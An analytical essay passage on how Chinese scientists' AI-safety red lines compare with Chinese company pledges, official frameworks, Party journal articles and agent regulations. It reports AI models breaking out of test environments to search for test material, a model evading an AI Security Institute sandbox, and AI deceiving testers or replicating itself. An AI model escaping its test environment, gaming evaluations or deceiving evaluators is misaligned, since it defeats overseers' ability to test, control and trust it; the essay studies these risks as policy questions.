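China also produced a domestic version. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The organiser was the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the MIIT guides and which has close ties to CAICT. The companies promised to:

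- assess the safety of models and services before making them public
- keep testing them throughout their life, including by red teaming and by checking that they behave as intended
- set up a system for managing security flaws and other risks, and deal with them promptly.

The list of signatories is impressive because it includes Alibaba and Tencent, and nobody from either company had signed an IDAIS statement. But the promises Zhang and colleagues quote don't set a level of ability at which a company must hold back a model. A company that found its model could help people make a pathogen would have to respond, but could decide for itself what to do.

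CnAISDA hosted an update of the company pledges at the World AI Conference in July 2025, so signatories had at least an organising role in the second version. In it, companies added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five new companies signed. DeepSeek did not sign again, according to AI Frontiers, and it seems to have suffered no consequences.

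For most of this period there was little sign that anyone checked whether companies kept their pledges. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though foreign companies' record was also patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers' safety frameworks with the European Union's voluntary code of practice. It lists a published framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it did not publish the results. A company could therefore have kept its promise to run tests without outsiders being able to confirm it.

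Outside testing made some progress in November 2026, when Concordia AI published a safety evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). These are good terms for an outside test, but DeepSeek chose the tester and is not obliged to commission another test or act on this one. If "0813" stands for 13 August, as in the names of earlier DeepSeek models, the findings appeared more than three months after the version they describe.

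DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind. European law uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it places binding duties on their developers. If DeepSeek was responding to that law, it would have influenced the evaluation more than Chinese scientists or the 2024 pledge did, although Tse, a signatory, heads the organisation that carried out the evaluation.

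At Zhipu, by contrast, three employees worked with Tse and four of his colleagues on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of models anyone can download. The guide may be the closest Zhipu has come to what it promised in Seoul, but it does not by itself commit the company to delay any of its models, including the self-trained one it is now planning.

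### The World Internet Conference reports

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. It grew out of an annual gathering that the CAC helps to organise, so the regulator is likely to notice its publications. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led its reports on AI safety in November 2025 and November 2026, and much of the writing group for both came from Zeng's institute.

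The first, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), mainly proposes systems for countries to build together. Countries would jointly monitor frontier models and regularly test them for dangerous abilities. Companies would have to assess risks by a common standard and share their findings. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend hazardous research, cut off its funding or halt a dangerous deployment. The paper compares this to the World Health Organization's emergency committees, which can meet quickly when a disease starts to spread.

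Suspending research goes further than the tests and pledges above because it could affect a model before any customer has used it. But the drafters left the power to suspend research to a future international arrangement centred on the United Nations, so a Chinese official could approve of the proposal without imposing anything on a Chinese company in the meantime.

The 2026 report is more specific about what should happen before a release. If a model could cause widespread harm that would be hard to reverse, Zeng's group recommends that:

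- testers look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the model's safeguards
- someone set the thresholds of ability in advance
- people keep the means to take over from the system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

The results could lead to stronger safeguards, limits on use or a delayed release. This is similar to the Shanghai framework, which the group cites, but it does not specify who should set the thresholds or whether a government could overrule a company that wanted to go ahead.

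The group also softened the language of the scientists' statements. It cites the Beijing statement and lists the same five dangers, but says they need "preventive safeguards and constraints", whereas the Beijing signatories wanted to forbid them. The group recommends caution in researching and using superintelligence until "adequate safety and controllability have been established". This resembles the first condition of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but without the prohibition or the requirement of public support.

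The milder wording may reflect the range of contributors, who include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, three state telecommunications companies, the website of the People's Daily and several foreign institutions. So many state bodies and companies were unlikely to agree on a call for a ban. The report is also evidence of how much caution Chinese institutions will accept in public. Testing before release and the ability to shut a system down are apparently uncontroversial, at least as recommendations. The writing group says its conclusions do not represent the position of any country or institution.

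The group observed that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's own statements whether its pledged safeguards are fully in place. It proposed reviewing the company's records, testing how the model behaves, and using technical methods such as hardware checks. It also assessed 24 countries and found that only about one in five had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI systems.

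### Who could enforce them

None of these texts or tests is legally binding.

| Item | Who could enforce it | Documented part of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA's founding text | Nobody | Institutes led by Yao and Xue hosted the launch; Fu and Zeng helped build the body |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Only a developer that adopts it | Lu co-wrote the test results; Tse heads the partner organisation |
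| Beijing-AISI's tests | Nobody | Zeng leads the institute and co-wrote the tests |
| CAICT's tests | Nobody directly, though the MIIT could use them | Two signatories work there; any part in the tests is unknown |
| Seoul commitments | The companies themselves | Zhipu signed; its chief executive had signed in Beijing |
| Chinese company commitments | The companies themselves; the MIIT could apply informal pressure | None known in 2024; CnAISDA hosted the 2025 update |
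| Concordia's DeepSeek evaluation | DeepSeek | Tse heads Concordia |
| Concordia and Zhipu's guide | Only a developer that adopts it | Tse is a co-author |
| World Internet Conference reports | Nobody | Zeng co-led both |

Since August 2023, China has required companies whose generative AI services can sway public opinion to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can enforce these rules, but they were not designed to test whether a model can copy itself or help someone make a pathogen. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's guidance, includes preventing loss of control as a principle but is not binding.

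Zhang and colleagues propose joining the two systems. Regulators would require tests for catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer would have to maintain a policy stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. Companies already submit to an assessment before release, so the state could add the new tests to that procedure. It would still need suitable tests, people able to judge the results, and a willingness to delay a Chinese model that passed the political checks but failed the new ones.

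## Scientists' warnings compared with official policy texts

China's enforceable AI rules still deal mainly with content, but officials now describe the technology much more like the scientists do. In September 2024, drafters working under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) described future AI that copies itself and seeks power. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), printed a warning that AI could threaten human survival. Scientists had published similar warnings before either text appeared, which is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it. Officials may have taken the wording from a source closer to them, and outsiders rarely know who drafted it.

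### Human control in 2023

On 18 July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people should keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, who briefed the same meeting, was blunter. He saw a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. MIRI quotes both speakers.

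Zeng had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement that spring, so scientists did warn first. But ambassadors rarely write such speeches on the day, and by July 2023 ChatGPT had drawn the attention of governments around the world to AI. A stop button is also an obvious safeguard to want. In the passages MIRI quotes, the closest Zhang comes to Zeng's warning is a reference to "risks beyond human control".

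Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for keeping AI under human control, came out in October 2023, the same month as the first IDAIS meeting, so its drafters can hardly have borrowed from the dialogues. The 2021 ethical norms from Xue Lan's committee are a more likely source. Sheehan also points to an early version of the Science article, which Andrew Yao and Xue co-wrote in October 2023 and which warned of "large-scale loss of life". In his account, the Party and government began to issue clearer and stronger statements after leading scientists gave their warnings. But the warnings and statements came within a few months of each other, so scientists and officials may simply have been reacting to ChatGPT.

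In November China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories were worried about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning roughly that a system might pursue something its makers didn't want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain hosted the summit and 28 parties besides China signed, so the signature shows that China's leaders were willing to accept this language, but not that Chinese scientists had persuaded them to propose it. China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, was a former AI researcher and probably understood the concepts without much help.

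### The Third Plenum decision and its explainer

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. One clause of its decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Party's English translation. Sheehan's more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a plan for a regulator. Both translate *anquan* as "safety", but the word can also mean "security".

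Sheehan addresses this ambiguity by looking at where the clause appears. It is in a subsection on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats, while the Party dealt briefly with AI-generated content in another section. He concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, rather than politically sensitive chatbots. This is a good argument, but it establishes only the scale of the danger. The clause would apply equally to a power cut caused by a faulty AI system and to a system that escaped its operators.

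The official explainer mentions jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not the scientists' concerns about loss of control and weapons. A later article in the People's Daily is closer to the scientists' position. It calls for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

The signatories asked for oversight at Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024, before the plenum did. Zhang Linghan's group also published its proposal for an AI law that March. But the plenum's clause has none of their specific measures, such as registering training runs, and there is no public evidence that a signatory helped draft it. If scientists had persuaded the Central Committee to worry about loss of control, the explainer would have been a natural place to mention it.

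Some analysts think foreigners read too much into such texts. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, warned in 2025 that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ from Western ones "in fundamental ways". It was responding to a growing belief among Western researchers that the two were converging. The warning is fair for the plenum decision, which barely defines the danger, but less convincing for a document that the CAC's experts published two months later.

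### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024. Zhang and colleagues say it was published by TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls the framework China's first explicit description of a future loss of control. The drafters thought nobody could rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. It might then compete with humans for control.

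Two of the five Beijing red lines, on replication and power seeking, appear in an official Chinese document six months after the Beijing meeting. The document also covers the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. No other official text is as close to the scientists' wording.

But the drafters can't have simply copied the Beijing statement. The Framework mentions self-awareness, which the statement doesn't, and describes replication as a risk, whereas the statement would ban it. The drafters could also have found the same ideas elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had both put tests for autonomous abilities into their safety policies in 2023. The first international scientific report on AI safety discussed loss of control in May 2024, though Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers on it. It is unclear whether any signatory helped TC260 or CNCERT with the Framework's text.

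The second version, of September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and copied itself. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and called for more agreement on a joint response. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including "AI breaking loose".

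The idea of a leap resembles the argument in Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun's 2021 paper on AGI, but the two texts are four years apart, and many foreigners had made the same argument. The drafters had probably written most of the second version by the time of the Shanghai IDAIS meeting, which took place only two months before that version appeared. The third version, reported on 1 September 2026, still includes the prevention of loss of control as a principle.

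None of the three versions is binding, so a developer that ignored the warning about self-copying would break no rule. However, later standards can cite the Framework. TC260 cited it in January 2025 when it drafted a plan for a system of AI safety standards.

Still, the Framework makes it hard to argue that Chinese officials use *anquan* only to mean political security. It describes AI that replicates itself and competes with people for control, which has nothing to do with rumours or "core socialist values". These are the same dangers the scientists warn about, and the Framework probably draws on some of the same papers.

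### Emergency planning and the April 2025 Politburo session

At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The readout doesn't describe any particular AI emergency. He repeated almost the same list at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and added laws and regulations.

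Official emergency planning for AI looks like a promising case of influence, because the signatories had asked for something similar. In Venice in September 2024, Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang joined a call for institutions devoted to AI "emergency preparedness". By December, TC260 had drafted a guide for companies on responding to generative AI emergencies. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and the Politburo session followed in April. Zhang and colleagues cite the Venice statement and the TC260 draft together as signs of "a broad consensus".

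The timing is weaker evidence of the scientists' influence because the Third Plenum had already placed its clause on AI in a subsection on emergency response in July 2024, two months before Venice. The state also had a template in Chinese law, which divides emergencies into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. TC260 applied these four phases to AI and took its ten types of incident from a 2023 standard.

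The content differs too. TC260's guide covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and secret tampering with models, and asks companies to monitor their systems' inputs and outputs. The Venice signatories were worried about catastrophes that a company might be unable to stop. Xue may have helped officials connect the two subjects, but no public record shows that he did.

The less dramatic phrase "agile governance" has a clearer link to Xue. In a 2025 white paper on national security, the State Council promised agile governance of new technologies such as AI. Xue's committee had made it one of its eight principles in June 2019. The term had already appeared in a 2018 World Economic Forum paper, so the committee may have helped to import it. It means adjusting rules quickly as technology changes. Nobody in government had much reason to oppose that, and it also suits companies, so the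 phrase can spread through official documents far more easily than a ban.

### The five red lines in official texts

The table compares the five red lines with the official texts. "Phrase" means that a text uses wording similar to the Beijing statement's, and "idea" means that it mentions a related danger in other words. None of these texts imposes an enforceable duty for any of the five lines.

| Official text | Self-copying or self-improvement | Power seeking | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Deception |
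|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None | Idea | Idea | None |
| Third Plenum decision and explainer, 2024 | None | None | None | None | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Phrase | Phrase | Phrase | Idea | None reported |
| Politburo readout, April 2025 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | None | Idea | None | None | None reported |
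| Qiushi article, November 2026 | Idea | None | None | Phrase | None |

The plenum decision and the Politburo readout, the two texts that came most directly from the Party leadership, contain none of the five, partly because such documents rarely go into technical detail. The leadership has therefore endorsed human control in general but no particular red line. The specific wording comes from standards committees and journals, whose texts the leaders can easily disown.

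Yao and the Shanghai signatories have warned about AI deception, and Chinese laboratories test for it, but officials have been slower to address it, at least in these documents. One reason may be that compliance with a red line on deception is the hardest to measure.

The term "red line" is poor evidence of influence because Chinese officials have long used it for limits that local governments must not cross, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. A writer who uses the term in an article on AI may not know of IDAIS.

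### Qiushi's warning about an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi published Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide. Most of the attention abroad went to one sentence, in which Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that there might even be major risks "threatening human survival".

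The sentence ends a long paragraph on dangers that cross borders, in which Qing Yuan also discusses forged recordings of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The attacks come closest to a Beijing red line, since criminals had reportedly used AI to automate them. Elsewhere in the article, Qing Yuan says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", which makes their abilities hard to predict.

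The Chinese term used for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is slightly ambiguous. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress. A more common translation is 智能爆炸, whose last two characters mean a literal explosion. But a burst of progress in which AI acquires its own goals and threatens human survival is still close to the scientists' idea.

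#### Who wrote it

The article's only byline is Qing Yuan (青原), and no public evidence connects that name to a particular scientist or ministry. It may well be a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles by their own staff or by a group of writers.

The journal's editors evidently supported the text. On 27 November Qiushi's website repeated the survival warning word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, this time under the name of one of its regular columns. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, who planned that piece, had also edited an earlier commentary on the website about AI escaping control. This suggests that the editors were interested in the subject and published the original article deliberately.

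#### Two readings

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan says the Qiushi article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi is the Central Committee's journal, and officials across the country read it for guidance on the Party's thinking. Its editors would be very unlikely to print that AI might threaten human survival if they thought the leaders objected. On this reading, the warning has moved from technical committees into the Party's mainstream.

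Others take the sentence as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. There is also considerable evidence for this reading. In his July speech, which Qing Yuan quotes at length, Xi called for human control, but the quoted passages don't mention human survival. Party journals also publish quite different opinions. In June 2026 Red Flag Manuscripts, a sister journal of Qiushi, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* by Yang Jianlei (2026). Yang described AI as a "production tool" without a will or consciousness of its own, and counted panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

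Even the website's commentary on Xi's speech was much milder. In *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, published two days after the speech, Qiushi's commentator listed the risks of biased algorithms, people trapped in information bubbles, and misuse of data, but also wrote that stability without speed is stagnation.

The two readings are mostly about different questions. Sheehan's is about how high such language has reached in the system, and he is probably right. But one sentence by an unidentified author can't show that the leadership has changed its policy, and the rest of the article suggests that it hasn't.

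#### What the article asks for

Qing Yuan's recommendations, which Qiushi's website reprinted in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, include developing risk-detection tools faster and promising industry "reasonable" room to experiment. They do not ask anyone to slow down. The same sentence of the text calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, without naming any.

In one respect the article directly contradicts the Beijing statement, whose signatories wanted an international audit of each country's rules. Qing Yuan wants countries to choose freely the form of governance that suits them and opposes imposing a single regulatory model. Qing Yuan also wants cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are sensible ways to build trust, but they would do little about an AI system with goals of its own.

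#### Where the sentence may have come from

Chinese scientists had used such language first. In 2021, Gao and Huang wrote about an intelligence explosion. In January 2026, the People's Daily printed a conversation with Zeng about superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. On 4 July, as the news site Guancha reported, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed. He added that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, which is close to what he had told the Security Council three years earlier.

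However, Qiushi's editors had closer sources. The expert commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned threats to human survival in connection with the 2025 Framework, so the November article was new mainly because it appeared in Qiushi. The editors also had a real example of AI escaping its constraints from July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for material about the test they were taking.

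*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), the commentary that Sheng and Zhou edited, appeared on Qiushi's website on 24 July and discussed the break-in. Zhong compared the models to an exam candidate who leaves the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary also retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up covering the planet with them. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and included Yann LeCun's objections.

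Zhong's article mentions no Chinese signatories. The most prominent warning it cites from a scientist is Hinton's. He took part in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, which is consistent with foreign arguments reaching Chinese officials partly through meetings in China, some of which the signatories helped to organise. But newspapers reported Hinton's views widely, so Chinese editors could also have read them there.

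Zhong used the incident to criticise American policy, arguing that it pays too little attention to safety. Meng Fanzhe (2026), writing in the People's Daily in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, instead pointed out that engineers investigating the break-in had turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, after the safeguards on closed models got in the way. Both writers took loss of control seriously, and both used it to support positions that China's government already held. An official who wanted to promote Chinese open models had reason to write about the incident even without advice from scientists.

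That argument became more awkward in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Qing Yuan refers to frontier models escaping constraints without naming a company or country, so the reference could cover both cases.

### Where the wording has become law

The clearest statutory change came in October 2025, when the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new text includes language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on overseeing AI security. This gives official concern about AI risk a basis in law but doesn't prohibit any of the abilities the scientists listed. Chinese criminal law punishes people who break into computers, with or without AI, but it doesn't make a company liable simply for building a model capable of breaking into them.

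The 2023 rules on generative AI are binding and require an assessment before release. TC260's main technical standard for these services, from April 2025, lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, unfair business practices and unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues think its numerical thresholds show that regulators are willing to set standards based on what models can do. The thresholds do show that regulators can define a passing score, but Zhang and colleagues' reading may be too optimistic. The standard is only recommended, and counting how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer is very different from measuring whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

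Rules for AI agents have come closer to the scientists' concerns. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers should get better at spotting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it, while users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times.

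This is the closest any Chinese regulator has come to putting the signatories' idea into practice. An agent that took administrator rights after its operator refused them would breach the Beijing line on power seeking, and a developer following the guidelines should be able to stop it. But the guidelines cover how agents behave in use and don't restrict which systems a company may build. The other risks they list, such as poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, are familiar cybersecurity problems. The drafters may have started from those problems and the spread of commercial agents, without drawing on IDAIS. They can't have been reacting to the OpenAI break-in, which happened two months later.

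A binding version may follow. Meng mentions a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agents, which the authorities appear to have commissioned but not yet brought into force. Companies would have to comply with it, whereas recommended standards are voluntary. In August Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

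Some officials have begun to discuss what form a prohibition could take. Zhang Hongshi (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, appeared in the People's Daily on 1 December 2026. Zhang, the head and Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wants the state to define safety red lines in a "negative list" and to keep audit records and human backup for high-risk systems. China already uses negative lists for foreign investment, and investors may enter any industry not listed. An AI version would turn red lines into law in a form bureaucrats know well, but it could also imply that companies may do anything the list leaves out. Zhang doesn't suggest any entries, and a provincial academy has no power to write the list.

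No Chinese regulator currently has a published power to halt a training run because a model might learn to copy itself, and no rule requires a developer to prove that it can't. The standard on agents is the best opportunity to change part of this. If its drafters require developers to prevent agents from copying themselves without permission, a Chinese regulator could enforce one of the Beijing red lines for the first time.

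## What international scientific dialogues have changed

A Chinese standard binds only companies that operate in China, so the Beijing signatories also wanted governments to agree on red lines. In 2024 China and the United States agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Chinese experts had already publicly proposed both ideas. But no known signatory appears in public accounts of the official 2026 talks, and neither government has said the talks covered any of the five Beijing red lines.

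### How a Track 2 dialogue is meant to work

In a Track 2 dialogue, experts from each country try to agree on the facts and then brief their own officials, who can raise an idea in formal talks or ignore it. Since no government takes part in the dialogue, neither side has conceded anything.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If American and Chinese experts agreed that this could happen, each group could tell its own government. Either government could then suggest a hotline without admitting that its own systems malfunction.

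R. David Edelman, a former White House official, takes part in the talks between Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says the participants explore ideas rather than policies, and governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials rarely have time for long discussions or detailed studies of their own, so he thinks outsiders can help most by supplying better ideas.

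Each step can fail. The experts may not have the facts, because companies keep much of the evidence about frontier models secret. American trade restrictions on BAAI also limit what its scientists can discuss with Americans. People who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks probably worry about them already, so their agreement may be weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

The briefing may have no effect. A Chinese professor's internal report may never reach a senior official, or the professor may soften it to suit the reader. American participants are often former officials, whose successors may not want their advice.

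Even officials who like an idea may be unable to use it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier official efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the official AI talks of May 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

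Deniability also makes success hard to prove. An official who takes an idea from a dialogue has no reason to say so, and participants have an incentive to believe their work mattered.

### What Soviet scientists achieved

The Beijing signatories wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in a Canadian village in 1957. Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist at Peking University, attended the first one. But Chinese scientists stayed away from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s, so the precedent is mostly Soviet and American.

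Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, studied Cold War contacts between Soviet and Western scientists in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He concluded that the contacts helped change Soviet policy, but often slowly, and mainly when a leader was willing to listen.

Missile defence is one of Evangelista's cases. In the 1960s American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that a shield against missiles would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. Many people in Moscow found this perverse, since defending one's own cities seemed obviously good. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when American leaders put it to him in June 1967. Five years later, the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Evangelista thinks that years of discussion among scientists helped prepare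 the Soviet side for it, though the cost and poor performance of the technology also mattered.

He found a more direct effect on nuclear testing. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet military wanted to resume. In 1986 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, arranged with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The project weakened the usual American objection that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its own soil, and gave Gorbachev a reason to extend the pause. Still, the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

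Evangelista attributes the pattern to how centralised the Soviet state was. Few outsiders could reach its leaders, but an adviser who persuaded the general secretary could change policy quickly. In the United States, outsiders could get a hearing more easily but had more difficulty changing policy, because Congress, the armed forces and companies could all block a change.

China under Xi resembles the Soviet Union in this respect, though not completely. Xi could order a red line, but he did not seem to manage the early AI rules himself, and the ministries that write such rules compete with one another. Scientists may therefore find it easier to influence a technical standard, and harder to get a ban, than Evangelista's account suggests.

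### Why China signed the test-ban treaty

China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 is a closer precedent. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a permanent ban would leave Chinese weapons designers with far less data than American ones.

Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard University examined the decision in *Social States* (2008), a book about how international institutions changed Chinese behaviour. In his account, Chinese leaders mainly worried about their country's image. Most of the world wanted the treaty, including many developing countries whose good opinion they valued, and they did not want China to be the country that blocked it. Johnston did not find a reward or threat large enough to explain the decision.

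Scientists played a supporting role in China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty. After China joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1980, it needed people who understood the technical questions, and a community of arms control specialists formed, partly inside the nuclear weapons laboratories. Some of them learned the subject from American scientists. They could tell their government how other countries would detect a secret test and what China would give up under a ban. But people in the weapons programme also wanted to finish their tests, and China carried out its last one on 29 July 1996, less than two months before it signed the treaty.

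The specialists made it easier for China to sign the treaty, but on Johnston's evidence they were not the main reason it did. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the conditions that helped scientists in these cases with the situation of the Chinese signatories.

| Condition | Nuclear cases | AI in China |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the top leader | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Xue Lan has lectured the Politburo, but not on AI |
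| A leader who wants to change course | Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race | Xi wants more control over AI but also faster growth |
| Experts from inside the industry | Weapons laboratories took part | Zhipu's leaders signed; nobody from Alibaba or Tencent signed an IDAIS statement from 2023 to 2025 |
| A ban that other countries can check | Earthquake sensors detect most tests from far away | No reliable way to see from abroad what a company is training |
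| A cost to refusing | China risked looking like the main obstacle to a popular treaty | The United States is the more visible obstacle |

Access is the condition closest to being met. Verification is far less developed for AI than for nuclear testing, where it took a long time to develop. A group of scientific experts began working on a global network of sensors in 1976, twenty years before the test-ban treaty. AI scientists have only recently begun to study how one country could check another's training runs.

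The harm to China's image from refusing a ban may matter even more. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China had to accept a burdensome ban in 1996 to protect its image, but in 2026 it can look cooperative without accepting any ban, because nobody expects the United States to agree to one.

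One condition may be more favourable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Both governments fear that small groups will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas no criminal gang could build a hydrogen bomb. This shared threat gives each government a reason to act even if it doesn't trust the other. According to Edelman, Chinese participants also say that AI is advancing too fast for their government to keep up.

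### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest candidate for a success of AI dialogues is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zeng Yi had asked for this in July 2023, in the UN Security Council briefing where he also warned of extinction. By then, the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security had been running for almost four years.

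But Beijing could also have taken the idea from American officials. The United States had adopted the same rule for its own arsenal in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The agreement also required little of China, since no nuclear power was proposing to let a computer decide when to use nuclear weapons. The dialogues may have helped Chinese officials understand the proposal, but they probably didn't determine the outcome.

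It also leaves a lot undecided. Sun Chenghao, another scholar at Fu's centre, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed "red lines" for such systems and to bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026). These differ from the five red lines in the Beijing statement, which does not mention nuclear command.

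### The signatories' work at the UN and on scientific reports

Zeng has the longest record at the UN. In October 2023 the secretary-general appointed him to a 39-member advisory body on AI, along with Zhang Linghan, whose group later proposed a Chinese AI law. In its final report in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

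The panel is a real institutional result, and Zeng, a signatory, helped produce it. But the Assembly asked it for summaries that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, and excluded military uses. The panel can therefore report that AI systems are learning to deceive their testers, but has no mandate to tell governments to ban such systems. China's government prefers to work through the UN, so it had good reason to support the panel even without Zeng's help.

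The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is closer to the first step of a Track 2 dialogue, because its purpose is to establish what scientists know. Governments nominated members to the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition, and Zeng represented China on it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the report's writers.

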